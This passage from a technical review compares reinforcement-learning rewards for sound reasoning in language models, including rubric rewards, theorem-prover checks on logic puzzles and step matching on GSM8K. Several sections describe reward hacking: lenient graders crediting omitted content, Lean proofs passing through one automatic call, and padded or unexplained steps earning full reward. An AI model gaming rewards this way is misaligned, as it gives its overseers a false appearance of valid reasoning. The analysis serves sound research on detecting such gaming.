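Unexplained jumps fell by 71%, but harmless errors rose by about three quarters. The researchers attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more places where an error can occur.

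One pair of solutions shows why this exchange could be worthwhile. In the problem, a point goes through the same sequence of reflections and shifts six times, and the task is to find its starting position from its final one. The answer-trained policy mistakenly undid the sequence only twice. It still got the right answer, because applying the sequence twice returns any point to where it began. The rubric-trained policy proved this and used it to find the answer, then miscalculated one coordinate in an unnecessary check at the end. Both solutions count as false positives, but only the rubric-trained policy's argument would still work if the sequence were applied five times instead of six.

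The counts are hard to interpret on their own because the paper doesn't give the number of right answers behind them. They also exclude flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, which the researchers justify by saying that a rubric reward can't correct those. But the exclusion probably makes the rubric-trained policy look better than it is, because that policy learned to get high marks, so more of its flawed solutions are likely to have received full marks.

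A separate check by human annotators does include the totals. It covers about 860 right answers, from four attempts per problem by each policy, and it makes the improvement look much smaller:

| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers checked | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, by human label | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, by human label | 152 (37.7%) | 153 (33.5%) |
| Flagged by Gemini | 185 (45.9%) | 204 (44.6%) |

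According to the human labels, the trace error rate fell by 4.2 points. The standard error of that difference is at least 3.3 points, and probably more because solutions to the same problem tend to share flaws, so the fall could be due to chance. Gemini's verdicts on the same solutions show a fall of only 1.3 points. However, the rubric-trained policy produced 21% more solutions that were sound. If both policies had the same number of attempts, the share of attempts that were sound was also 21% higher.

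The trace error rate can stay nearly constant despite a large drop in unexplained jumps if milder flaws replace them. If right answers rose by 13% in the larger sample, as they did in the human check, jumps per right answer fell by about 75% and harmless errors per right answer rose by about 55%. The published results of the human check don't separate flaws by type, so they can't be used to confirm this shift.

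The rubric-trained policy apparently answered more problems correctly in the human check than the answer-trained one (139 compared with 121), which may hide some of the improvement. The additional problems were probably harder, which would raise its trace error rate. Suppose they contributed 30 of its 457 right answers and 20 of those with flawed traces. On the remaining problems, its trace error rate would be 133 out of 427, or 31%. Publishing the results for the problems that both policies solved would help show whether the difference in accuracy hides some of the improvement.

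The paper reports *Verified Pass@N*, which is CoT-Pass@K with Gemini as the judge. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one accepted solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. Among the problems each policy could answer, the share with an accepted solution therefore rose from slightly under half to three quarters.

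With so many attempts, the metric is a poor measure of how often a policy reasons well. If a policy solves a problem validly once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024. The gain therefore shows that the rubric-trained policy can find valid solutions to more problems. A user who asks for one solution would care more about the trace error rate or soundness.

### Gemini as teacher and judge

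Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the finished policies. As with FAPO's judge, flaws that Gemini misses could have gone unpenalized in training and then uncounted in the results. The judging prompt also listed the six types of flaw that the rubrics had targeted, although it included an instruction to report any others. PROF's audit, by contrast, used a judge that had no part in the reward.

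Judges can favour models that learned from them. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), a measure of this bias averaged 19.3% when the model that generated the training data was derived from the judge and used the same instructions, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same model series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. The models trained on that data imitated the generated text, whereas the rubric-trained policy learned from scores on its own solutions, so it had less chance to pick up Gemini's style.

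Mang and colleagues cite the human labels in their defence. Gemini's verdicts matched the annotators' on 88.1% of solutions, with a precision of 98.1%, a recall of 83.2% and an F1 of 0.90. The researchers conclude that Gemini very rarely flags a sound solution, but their figures treat *sound* solutions as the target, so the precision means that the solutions Gemini accepted were nearly always sound. Its flags were much less reliable, since the annotators judged 93 of the 388 flagged solutions, almost one in four, to be sound.

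The comparison between policies depends more on whether Gemini graded them alike. It wrongly flagged 16.3% of the answer-trained policy's sound solutions and 17.1% of the rubric-trained policy's. It caught 94.7% of the answer-trained policy's flawed solutions and 99.3% of the rubric-trained policy's. If anything, Gemini was slightly stricter with the rubric-trained policy, which it had helped to train. This is good evidence that the policy had not learned to make errors that Gemini misses, at least after 200 training steps.

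The check doesn't show whether the benefit came from the rubrics or from Gemini. The researchers say the obvious control, having Gemini score solutions without a rubric, would take too many calls. They estimate 200 calls per problem, for 10 solutions with 20 steps each, compared with one call to write a rubric. But scoring each solution as a whole would take only 10 calls per problem, and Gemini had already scored many solutions that way to train the reward model. A small model trained on scores Gemini gave without rubrics would have been a practical control.

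Longer training against a weaker grader can cause problems that this experiment would not reveal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports on policies trained with rubrics for medical and science questions, whose answers were then re-marked by three leading models from different companies. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, all three judges rejected 39% of the credits that a policy had newly started to earn on rubric items early in medical training, and 65% later. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

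In about a third of the wrongly credited items, the grader gave credit for content that the answer had only implied or left out. A grader this lenient would accept an unexplained jump in a mathematical solution. Even with the stronger grader, judges who saw no rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less often factually correct. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to rubrics that mostly reward including particular content, so a better grader can't solve the problem if the rubric doesn't penalise the errors that matter.

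## Logic puzzles in which a theorem prover checks every step

A theorem prover gives no credit for content that a step only implies, but it can check only formulas. Logic puzzles suit it because their premises are easy to write as formulas. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduces PRoSFI (process reward over structured formal intermediates), which trains a policy on such puzzles with a reward that depends on a prover's check of every step. On hard problems, 76% of its solutions were sound, compared with 22% for a policy trained on answers, though the two were almost equally accurate. The effect was far larger than that of PROF, FAPO or the rubric rewards. However, the two policies also differed in their prompts and output formats.

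### How the prover checks a step

One example problem has these premises, along with an irrelevant one about someone called Candy:

- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, then she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage will stand up for their principles.

The question is whether it is true or false that Hattie does not gain community respect. The policy first reasons in prose, then restates its reasoning as a list of structured steps. Here is the list for this problem, with the formulas put into English:

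| Identifier | Premises used | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | Universal instantiation and modus ponens | Hattie stands up for her principles |
| h_goal_false | h1, s1 | Modus ponens | It is false that Hattie does not gain community respect |

The last step's identifier and conclusion must match one of the answer options.

To check s1, a prover such as Z3 can take h3 and h4, add the statement that Hattie does *not* stand up for her principles, and look for a situation in which all three are true. There is none, so the step follows. If the policy had listed only h4, the prover would have found a situation in which Hattie lacks moral courage, and the step would have failed. So a step can fail for lack of justification even when its conclusion is true.

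The check ignores rule names, so a step that names the wrong rule can pass. The prover also fills in missing reasoning. For example, a single step that cites h1, h3 and h4 and concludes that Hattie gains respect would pass, although it skips the part about her principles. Chen and colleagues limit this by requiring each step to cite fewer than five premises.

### A reward for fully verified traces

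PRoSFI gives one process reward to the whole trace. A right answer earns 1.0 if the theorem prover verifies every step and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. The outcome reward it is compared with gives 1.0 for any right answer in the right format and 0.1 for a wrong one.

Suppose 8 traces for one problem all have the right format. Two are right and fully verified, four are right but contain a step that fails, and two are wrong. GRPO would score them as follows:

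| Reward | Right and verified | Right, not verified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| PRoSFI | +1.68 | −0.37 | −0.95 |

PRoSFI makes the unverified right answers less likely, whereas the outcome reward makes them more likely. Even if no trace were fully verified, the right answers would score above the wrong ones, so a policy that can't yet write a valid proof can learn to answer correctly. As with FAPO, training can continue once every answer is right, as long as some traces fail verification.

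An unnecessary step adds nothing to this reward and may fail. If each step has a 3% chance of failing, ten steps all pass 74% of the time and five steps 86% of the time. The reward therefore favors fewer, larger steps, which makes the limit on cited premises important.

Rewarding every valid step would bring padding back, because a model could earn rewards for steps like "Hattie has moral courage or she doesn't", which any prover accepts but which doesn't help solve the puzzle. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed SPRING, the method in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, to address this problem. SPRING rewards a step only if it follows from the puzzle's premises but not from the policy's earlier steps alone, and it penalises contradictions. Training with SPRING led to higher accuracy than training with outcome rewards on three logic benchmarks, and Ali and colleagues also report shorter successful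 traces and fewer contradictions.

### Soundness at nearly equal accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 problems from ProverQA, a synthetic dataset of short stories with known logical structure. They removed the problems whose answer is "uncertain", leaving only true/false questions. In a separate experiment, they used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which islanders are truth-tellers and which are liars. The training puzzles had three to seven islanders.

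Each policy attempted every test problem 16 times, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged whether the reasoning was sound. The trace error rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and soundness.

| Test problems | Reward | Accuracy | Soundness | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | Outcome | 91.31% | 21.97% | 75.9% |
| ProverQA, hard | PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 18.2% |
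| ProverQA-Extra | Outcome | 86.96% | 11.87% | 86.4% |
| ProverQA-Extra | PRoSFI | 91.94% | 56.10% | 39.0% |
| Knights and Knaves, 4 people | Outcome | 99.81% | 69.13% | 30.7% |
| Knights and Knaves, 4 people | PRoSFI | 99.75% | 90.50% | 9.3% |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 people | Outcome | 94.25% | 47.94% | 49.1% |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 people | PRoSFI | 97.38% | 80.94% | 16.9% |

ProverQA-Extra contains 128 harder problems generated with a different story-writing model. Puzzles with eight people are also harder than anything in the training set. PRoSFI's advantage remained on both sets of problems, although 39% of its right answers on ProverQA-Extra still had flawed reasoning.

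On the four-person puzzles, the trace error rate fell from 31% to 9%. This is the cleanest comparison because both policies answered nearly every puzzle correctly, so differences in which puzzles they solved can't explain the fall.

Chance can't explain the gap on the hard ProverQA problems either, although there were only 64 of them. Soundness differed by 54 points, and the standard error of that difference would be only about 7 points even if the 16 attempts at each problem were all sound or all unsound.

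Before training, the model had 46.0% accuracy and 9.0% soundness on the hard problems, which gives a trace error rate of about 80%. Answer-only training doubled its accuracy but lowered the trace error rate only to 76%. By these figures, the reasoning behind right answers improved slightly, although Chen and colleagues write that outcome rewards can make reasoning less faithful.

### Why unsound traces were usually right

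On the hard problems, 78.0% of the outcome-trained policy's traces were unsound, and 69.3% were unsound but reached the right answer, assuming every wrong answer had an unsound trace. An unsound trace therefore reached the right answer 89% of the time. This rate is ε in the model from Ye and colleagues.

The policy would get 89% of true/false questions right in its unsound traces if it reliably found the answer in 78% of them and guessed at random in the rest. Unsound traces were also right about 89% of the time on puzzles with eight people, where guessing explains even less because there are 256 possible answers.

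One explanation is that the policy gets the answer from computation it doesn't write down, which could be a proper derivation or a guess from common sense. In one trace that Chen and colleagues describe, a man called Alvaro faces adversity and either stays motivated or pursues his goals. The policy concludes that he overcame the challenge. Such stories usually end that way, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If the stories in ProverQA tend to agree with common sense, guessing like this would often give the right answer.

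The other explanation is that the judge may reject a trace for one loose step even when the remaining steps support the answer. This seems likely for many of the eight-person puzzles, because it would be difficult to work out eight roles without writing down any useful reasoning.

Several tests could separate these explanations:

- A prover could check each rejected step against *all* the premises instead of only the ones cited. If most rejected steps follow, the policy's conclusions were sound but poorly justified, and the judge was strict. If most do not, the answers came from somewhere else.
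- The policy could answer immediately, without written reasoning, as in the experiment by Mang and colleagues. High accuracy would point to unwritten computation.
- Invented words could replace terms such as "overcame the challenge". This would remove the help from common sense and leave the logic unchanged.

Altering a written step to see whether the answer changes would also help. Chen and colleagues ran none of these tests.

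### The judge and the prose

As in PROF's audit, the judge had no part in the reward. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on 10 outputs from each policy and agreed with all of them for the outcome-trained policy. Eight of that policy's outputs had invalid deductions, one misread a premise and one was sound. Of the PRoSFI outputs, five had invalid deductions, three were sound and two were essentially sound, though one of these used an unnecessary premise and the other misnamed a rule. Chen and colleagues call the judge slightly too strict on the PRoSFI policy. If so, the true gap between the policies is larger than the measured one.

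Ten outputs per policy are too few to correct the published rates, and the PRoSFI sample also looks unusual. The judge apparently found fault with 7 of the 10 outputs, compared with 24% of all PRoSFI outputs on the hard problems and 44% on ProverQA-Extra. The researchers don't explain how they chose the sample. However, they agreed that 9 of the outcome-trained policy's 10 outputs had real errors, which is some evidence that the judge's strictness isn't the main explanation for that policy's results.

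A verified list of steps also doesn't guarantee that the prose before it is sound. The prover checks only the formulas, so the policy loses no reward for writing a false sentence if it leaves that sentence out of the list. The reward still influences the prose somewhat, because GRPO changes the probability of every output token, and prose that leads to valid steps becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues use "reasoning path" for the prose, so the judge's verdicts presumably cover it, which would mean the improvement isn't confined to the formulas.

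*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a more direct check that translates each prose step into a formula and tests it with Z3, so the result depends on the quality of the translation.

### Prompts, formats and the attempt with Lean

The PRoSFI policy was given numbered premises, each in English and as a formula, and chose between true and false. The prompt printed in the paper for the outcome-trained policy has only plain English and offers "Uncertain" as a third option, although this was never the right answer. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues describe that policy's prompt as containing formal, numbered premises, so it is unclear exactly what prompt the policy received.

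The difference could matter a great deal. In another flawed trace, the outcome-trained policy reads that a character called Miracle is community-oriented and infers that she is not self-centred and therefore selfless. "Not self-centred" and "selfless" sound nearly the same in English, but in formulas "self-centred" and "selfless" are separate symbols, connected only if a premise connects them. A prompt with formulas would probably prevent some of these errors under any reward, and so would having to list the premises behind each step. The paper and its appendices don't include the obvious control, which is a policy with PRoSFI's prompt and output format but only an outcome reward.

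The closest thing is a failed variant with the same reward scheme, in which the policy wrote complete proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Only 13.77% of its outputs on the hard problems and 4.35% on ProverQA-Extra earned the full reward. The proofs that passed were mostly a single call to one of Lean's automatic procedures and had little to do with the prose, so the policy could earn the full reward without reasoning well.

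Chen and colleagues write that both accuracy and soundness fell below those of the outcome-trained policy. Their table shows this only for ProverQA-Extra, where accuracy was 83.15% and soundness 10.45%. On the hard problems, both were higher than the outcome-trained policy's, at 92.29% and 33.11%. The trace error rate there was 64%, compared with 76% for the outcome-trained policy and 18% for PRoSFI. Since the policy rarely received the full reward, part of its gain over the outcome-trained policy may come from the prompt or the formal output.

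Small models can now learn from Lean more successfully. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write one argument for a statement, one against it and one for leaving it undecided. The first two included Lean proofs, and each argument received its own reward. Average accuracy was 1.8% to 6.4% higher than with the strongest alternatives, but this doesn't show whether the reasoning in the models' prose became more valid.

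When the whole solution is a Lean proof, false positives are not an issue, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kim (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, found that in most settings, a policy rewarded for individual proof steps still proved more theorems than one trained with outcome rewards.

### Both rewards with the same format

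Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. They trained some policies with an outcome reward and others with PRoSFI's reward, using the same prompt, structured output and starting model for both. The starting model had already learned the format. Z3 then checked whether each step followed from the premises it cited. A stricter test also required the step to fit the rule it named.

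| Model and test problems | Reward | Accuracy | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all | Outcome | 96.1% | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, all | PRoSFI | 96.2% | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | Outcome | 90.3% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | PRoSFI | 92.1% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all | Outcome | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all | PRoSFI | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |

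The verdicts on the formulas are very reliable. The researchers rechecked outputs from three of their Qwen2.5 policies with three other provers and got identical rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 2,000 of the steps without seeing the provers' results and agreed with 99.7% of their definite verdicts after weighting.

PRoSFI's advantage was much smaller when the format was held fixed. At almost equal accuracy, it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's steps that logically follow by 0.9 points overall and 1.8 points on hard problems. The effect on whole traces is larger because errors accumulate across steps. If a proof has eight steps that fail independently, then at the hard-problem rates 47% of proofs would be fully valid with the outcome reward and 55% with PRoSFI. In the original experiment, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from 24% to 82%. Much of that larger gap could therefore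 come from the prompt and the output format.

The rerun can't show how much. Chen and colleagues had not released their code, so Zhang, Mao and colleagues had to rebuild PRoSFI from its description. They also trained only a small set of added weights, with smaller batches. Their Qwen2.5 policy was only 60% accurate on a test that included "uncertain" problems. At a pass rate of 63% per step, an eight-step proof would pass completely only about 2% of the time, so the policy would rarely earn the full reward on long problems and would have little chance to learn from it. The rerun also doesn't show which reward led to sounder prose, because Z3 checked only the formulas.

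The researchers' own method, Proof-R1, gives each step a process reward. A correctly formatted step earns 0.1 if it doesn't follow logically, 0.3 if it follows but misuses its rule or adds nothing new, and 1.0 if it passes every check. Only the steps that lead to a right answer get credit for it. A policy can therefore learn from the valid steps in a proof that fails elsewhere, which PRoSFI's single reward doesn't allow.

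On hard problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 92.6% accuracy; 93.6% of its steps followed logically, and 90.2% also fit the rule they named. For Qwen2.5 on all problems, 70.2% of steps followed and 41.2% also fit their rule. Compared with the outcome reward, the share of steps that followed rose by only 2 to 3 points, while the share that also fit their rule rose by 17 and 29 points. The second gain is harder to interpret as better reasoning, because a step that names the wrong rule can still be valid, yet under the stricter test it fails, along with every later step that cites it.

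## Rewarding a small model for matching reference calculations

Grade-school arithmetic allows a simpler check than a theorem prover, which needs formulas. Each GSM8K problem comes with a worked solution, so a short program can compare the result of each step in a trace with the results in that solution. In July 2026, three researchers at New York University used this comparison as a process reward to train a small model. According to their abstract, the process reward led to higher step validity than the outcome reward, but their results table shows the opposite.

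### The matching reward

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO, the same model and algorithm Samineni and colleagues used on GSM8K. Their process reward is a single score for the whole trace, equal to the share of steps whose result matches a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for length.

In one of their examples, James needs crepe paper for a 20-by-15-foot rectangle, and the right answer is its perimeter, 70 feet. One policy doubled the sides to get 40 and 30, then added them to get 70. If the reference solution contains the same three calculations, this trace scores 3 out of 3 before the length penalty. The policy trained on answers multiplied 20 by 15 and answered 300 square feet, which would score 0 out of 1.

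Small models may need this kind of help because they often fail every attempt at a problem. The researchers sampled five traces per problem. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all five traces are wrong in 59% of groups, and the outcome reward provides no training signal for those groups. Matching can still favor the trace that got furthest, and it takes almost no compute. By contrast, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that the completions used to estimate Monte Carlo step values made up 91% of all tokens generated in training.

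The researchers trained one policy on the process reward alone, one on the outcome reward alone, and three on mixes of the two, with process reward weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

### Validity on 45 questions

GPT-4o judged the policies' traces on 45 test questions. The counts below are calculated from the published shares.

| Training | Reported accuracy | Valid traces | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.56 | 25 of 45 |
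| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 18 of 45 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 10 of 45 |
| Mix, 0.9 process and 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 27 of 45 |

The process-only policy had the fewest valid traces, 18 percentage points below the outcome-only policy. The standard error of that gap is about 10 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent, so chance could explain it. A paired test would be better because both policies answered the same questions, but it requires the verdict on each question. Its p-value would be 0.008 if all 10 of the process-only policy's valid traces were on questions where the outcome-only policy's trace was also valid, and 0.18 if none were.

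The gap to the untrained model is clearer, at 33 points, or more than three standard errors. The mix gave the best result here but did about as well as the untrained model, so this result is no evidence that training made the steps more valid.

These calculations account only for chance differences in which questions were sampled. The researchers trained each policy once, and a different random seed might have produced different policies, so they call their accuracy differences indicative. Singh and colleagues averaged over 54 seeds to measure one accuracy gain of 1.7 points. Their published interval implies that the gap between single pairs of runs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A ten-point gap would be large compared with that variation, but nobody has measured how much the validity of traces varies between runs.

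The judge, GPT-4o, adds more uncertainty because it did poorly when Samineni and colleagues tested it on traces of this kind. Its false alarms may have mostly affected the process-only policy, whose traces were apparently the longest.

The validity figures cover traces with wrong answers as well as right ones, so they also depend on accuracy. If each policy's accuracy on the 45 questions matched its reported accuracy, the trace error rate (the share of right answers with invalid reasoning) was at least 65% for the process-only policy, at least 26% for the outcome-only policy and at least 2% for the mix. Zheng and colleagues found a rate of only 3.5% on GSM8K in other models. Either the process reward severely damaged the reasoning behind right answers, or the process-only policy got far fewer than 63.73% of the 45 questions right.

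### Is 63.73% an accuracy?

The second explanation is plausible, because the 63.73% may not be an accuracy. The researchers' accuracy figures come from a log entry called "reward/mean@1". According to walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, this entry is the mean reward on the validation problems, and a separate entry, "acc/mean@1", records how often the model is right. The researchers trained with the open-source library verl, which supports validation only through a reward function, according to a code comment reproduced in verl's *PPO Ray Trainer*. If the researchers used each policy's training reward for validation, the process-only figure would be an average step score, and only the outcome-only figure would be an accuracy.

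The numbers fit this reading. The test set had 1,319 problems, and 709 right answers give 53.75%. But no whole number of right answers gives 63.73%, since 840 gives 63.68% and 841 gives 63.76%. An average of fractional step scores can fall between those two values.

It would also explain why the mix with a process weight of 0.1 did worse than the outcome reward alone, even though reported accuracy generally rose with the weight on the process reward. The researchers suggest that the two rewards gave conflicting signals. Suppose instead that every policy trained with some process reward had an accuracy of 50% and an average step score of 64%. If each policy were scored by its own reward, the process-only policy would get 64%, and the three mixes would get 62.6%, 57% and 51.4%. The last figure is below the 53.75% for the outcome reward alone, so the published pattern could appear even if the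 weights made no difference to the policies.

The study therefore can't show that step matching improved accuracy by ten points, and it can't compare the policies' steps at equal accuracy. Another paper, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), reports that several process rewards, including rule-based matching of intermediate values, gave no meaningful learning signal across three model sizes and two datasets.

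### Correct steps in an inconsistent trace

The researchers describe the process-only policy's traces as arithmetically grounded but structurally inconsistent. Those traces differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.49 steps, compared with 3.64 for the outcome-only policy. The abstract also reverses this comparison. GSM8K problems typically take two to eight steps, so an average difference of 6.49 must come mostly from extra steps.

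Rewarding matches makes this behavior likely because each step earns credit for its own result, whether or not it is consistent with the other steps. Suppose a trace about James correctly works out 40, 30 and 70, then doubles 20 again and concludes that he needs 40 feet. If the program lets a reference result match more than once, all four steps match, although the conclusion contradicts the third step. Repeating a matching step would also raise the average, as padding does under a learned PRM. The length penalty should have discouraged such repetition but was evidently too weak. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that a model responded to step-level rewards in a similar way, by writing correct steps that added no information.

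Even without repetition, averaging step scores penalizes extra steps too little. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, contrasts the expected number of correct steps with the probability that every step is correct. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step trace is fully correct 60% of the time and a twenty-step trace 36% of the time. The expected average step score is 0.95 in both cases, so a policy rewarded for the average is not penalized for adding the ten extra steps.

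Length alone could explain much of the process-only policy's lower validity. Suppose reference solutions average 4 steps and both policies differ from them in length only by adding steps. The outcome-only policy would then average about 7.6 steps and the process-only policy about 10.5. If a step is equally likely to be sound under either policy, a validity of 40% at the shorter length implies 28% at the longer one. That would account for 12 points of the 18-point gap.

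Emadi shows that the obvious remedy, giving credit only when every step is correct, weakens the learning signal in long traces. In a 100-step trace where each step has a 95% chance of being correct, improving a step's chance changes the all-correct objective only 0.6% as much as it changes the expected number of correct steps. Emadi proposes training first on the expected number of correct steps and shifting towards the all-correct objective as the policy improves. For a ten-step trace with the same chance per step, the ratio is 63%, so grade-school problems hardly need such a schedule.

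A stricter scoring rule would not catch errors that the step check misses. Emadi scored 50 GSM8K traces with an automatic check of intermediate calculations. Eight had a wrong final answer although at least 80% of their steps passed. Emadi presents these as a failure of additive scoring, but in six of them every step passed, so a rule requiring all steps to pass would still have accepted those six. Their errors were in setting up the problem or extracting the final answer.

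A checker can detect contradictions between steps only if it reads those steps together. A conventional process reward model (PRM) reads the question and the trace up to the current step. *GPRM* (2026) proposes a PRM that also reads the later steps, because some steps can be recognized as useful only after seeing what follows. Matching a result to a list of reference calculations uses less context than either PRM.

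The answer check supplies some of the missing connection between steps, since a trace that contradicts itself often ends with the wrong number. This may be why the mix had 27 valid traces and the process-only policy had 10. Even with a weight of 0.1, the answer can determine what the policy learns when the step scores are close, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five traces for a problem all have a step score of 0.8, and two have the right answer. The rewards are 0.82 for the right ones and 0.72 for the wrong ones, which GRPO converts to +1.22 and −0.82. A pure outcome reward would produce the same values.

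### Other valid routes to the answer

A reference solution shows only one way to solve the problem. James could also add 20 and 15 to get 35, then double it to get 70. This is valid, but only the 70 matches the reference, so the trace scores 1 out of 2. A trace that finds 40 and 30 and then multiplies them to get 1,200 square feet scores 2 out of 3. Before the length penalty, the wrong solution gets a higher process reward than the right one.

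Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use step matching for problems with images and prevent this by making credit for matching depend on a right answer. *H-GRPO* (2026) likewise multiplies the credit for matching steps by the answer reward. Li and colleagues also let each reference step match only once, in order, so repeating a result earns nothing. Their reward, again one score for the whole trace, is

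0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × match × (1 + 0.15 × consistent).

Here "match" is the share of the trace's steps that match, and the other terms are 1 or 0. "Consistent" means that the last step's result agrees with the stated answer. For correctly formatted traces about James, the rewards would be:

| Trace | Match | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 70 | 3/3 | 1.21 |
| 35, 70 | 1/2 | 0.78 |
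| 40, 30, 1,200 | 2/3 | 0.10 |
| 70 in a single step, without explanation | 1/1 | 1.21 |

The wrong solution now earns the least. The other valid route still earns less than the reference route, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such derivations may not get full credit. The last row shows a more serious problem for validity, since an unexplained jump to the answer gets the full reward. This happens because the score depends on the share of the policy's steps that match the reference, not on how much of the reference they cover. Li and colleagues report answer accuracy, which doesn't show whether policies exploit this.

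An LLM judge can replace exact matching with a looser comparison. *ExpRL* (2026) instructs its judge to allow a different approach only if the step explicitly supports the same necessary intermediate claims as the reference. A proof that doesn't need those claims would still lose credit.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, remove the penalty for reaching the right answer by a different route from the reference. They split a trace into segments and reward each segment for the new reference results it reaches. Reaching a later result also counts as reaching all the results leading up to it, so any trace with the right answer gets full credit in total. They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as those under an outcome reward, provided some policy can always reach the answer.

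This is fair to the trace that goes through 35, but like an outcome reward, it gives every trace that reaches the right answer through flawed steps the same total as a sound solution. The split between segments can even favor skipping a step. If a trace derives 40 in one segment and then writes 70 without explanation in the next, the second segment gets credit for both remaining results. Fu and colleagues designed the reward for problems so hard that a policy almost never reaches the answer, where partial credit for wrong traces matters most.

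## Rewards for grounded steps and for reasoning the model uses

Matching a step to a reference calculation tests whether its result is right, but when a question comes with documents, a step can be right without being supported by them. In one example from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of human-labelled traces, the question asks for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The model wrote that his club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and gave the right answer, Stockholm Arlanda. The claim about Bromma is true, but none of the supplied passages contain it, so a reader who has only the passages can't check it.

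A step can also be true and well supported without influencing the answer. Three studies from 2026 rewarded steps for being well supported, and a fourth rewarded them for influencing the answer. Two of the first three used methods named FaithRL, although the methods have little in common.

### Credit for supported steps only

In *FaithRL: Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions that combine facts from several passages. Some questions lacked a passage needed for the answer, and the correct response to those was "I don't know".

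The outcome reward depends on how well the model did before training. The reward for a right answer equals the model's initial share of wrong answers, the penalty for a wrong answer equals its initial share of right ones, and an unnecessary refusal gets 0. If a model starts with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, a right answer gets 0.163 and a wrong one gets −0.592. On an answerable question, answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163) = 78%.

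GRPO converts these rewards into a score A for each trace. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then compares every sentence with a list of the facts needed for the answer. With V as 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, the sentence's share of the score is

(1 − α)V + α if A is positive, and (1 − α)(1 − V) + α otherwise.

The researchers set α to 0. In a trace with a score of +0.8, supported sentences get +0.8 and unsupported ones get 0. In a trace with a score of −1.2, unsupported sentences get −1.2 and supported ones get 0. This is a mild process reward for each step, because an unsupported sentence in a trace with a right answer doesn't become less probable, much like a trace that PROF discards. If every trace for a question is right, all the scores are zero and the sentence checks have no effect.

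For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FaithRL raised the share of supported sentences from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while outcome-only GRPO hardly changed it. Average accuracy over three sets of test questions was similar, at 82.4% after FaithRL and 82.8% after GRPO, but FaithRL shifted the model from answering to refusing. After FaithRL, the model answered 70.7% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 78.2% after GRPO, and correctly refused 94.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 87.5%.

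Gui and colleagues also tested the policies on mathematics, with the reference solution as the list of facts:

| Test problems | Training | Accuracy | Supported steps in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Outcome only | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | FaithRL | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| MATH-500 | Outcome only | 46.6% | 55.0% |
| MATH-500 | FaithRL | 53.6% | 64.2% |

The paper reports a larger rise on GSM8K, from 52.3% to 68.3%, and describes it as a rise among right answers. Those figures divide the supported steps in right answers by the steps in all traces, so they rise with accuracy even if the reasoning behind right answers stays the same. The correct comparison is the share of steps in right answers that are supported, which rises from 72.7% to 79.5%.

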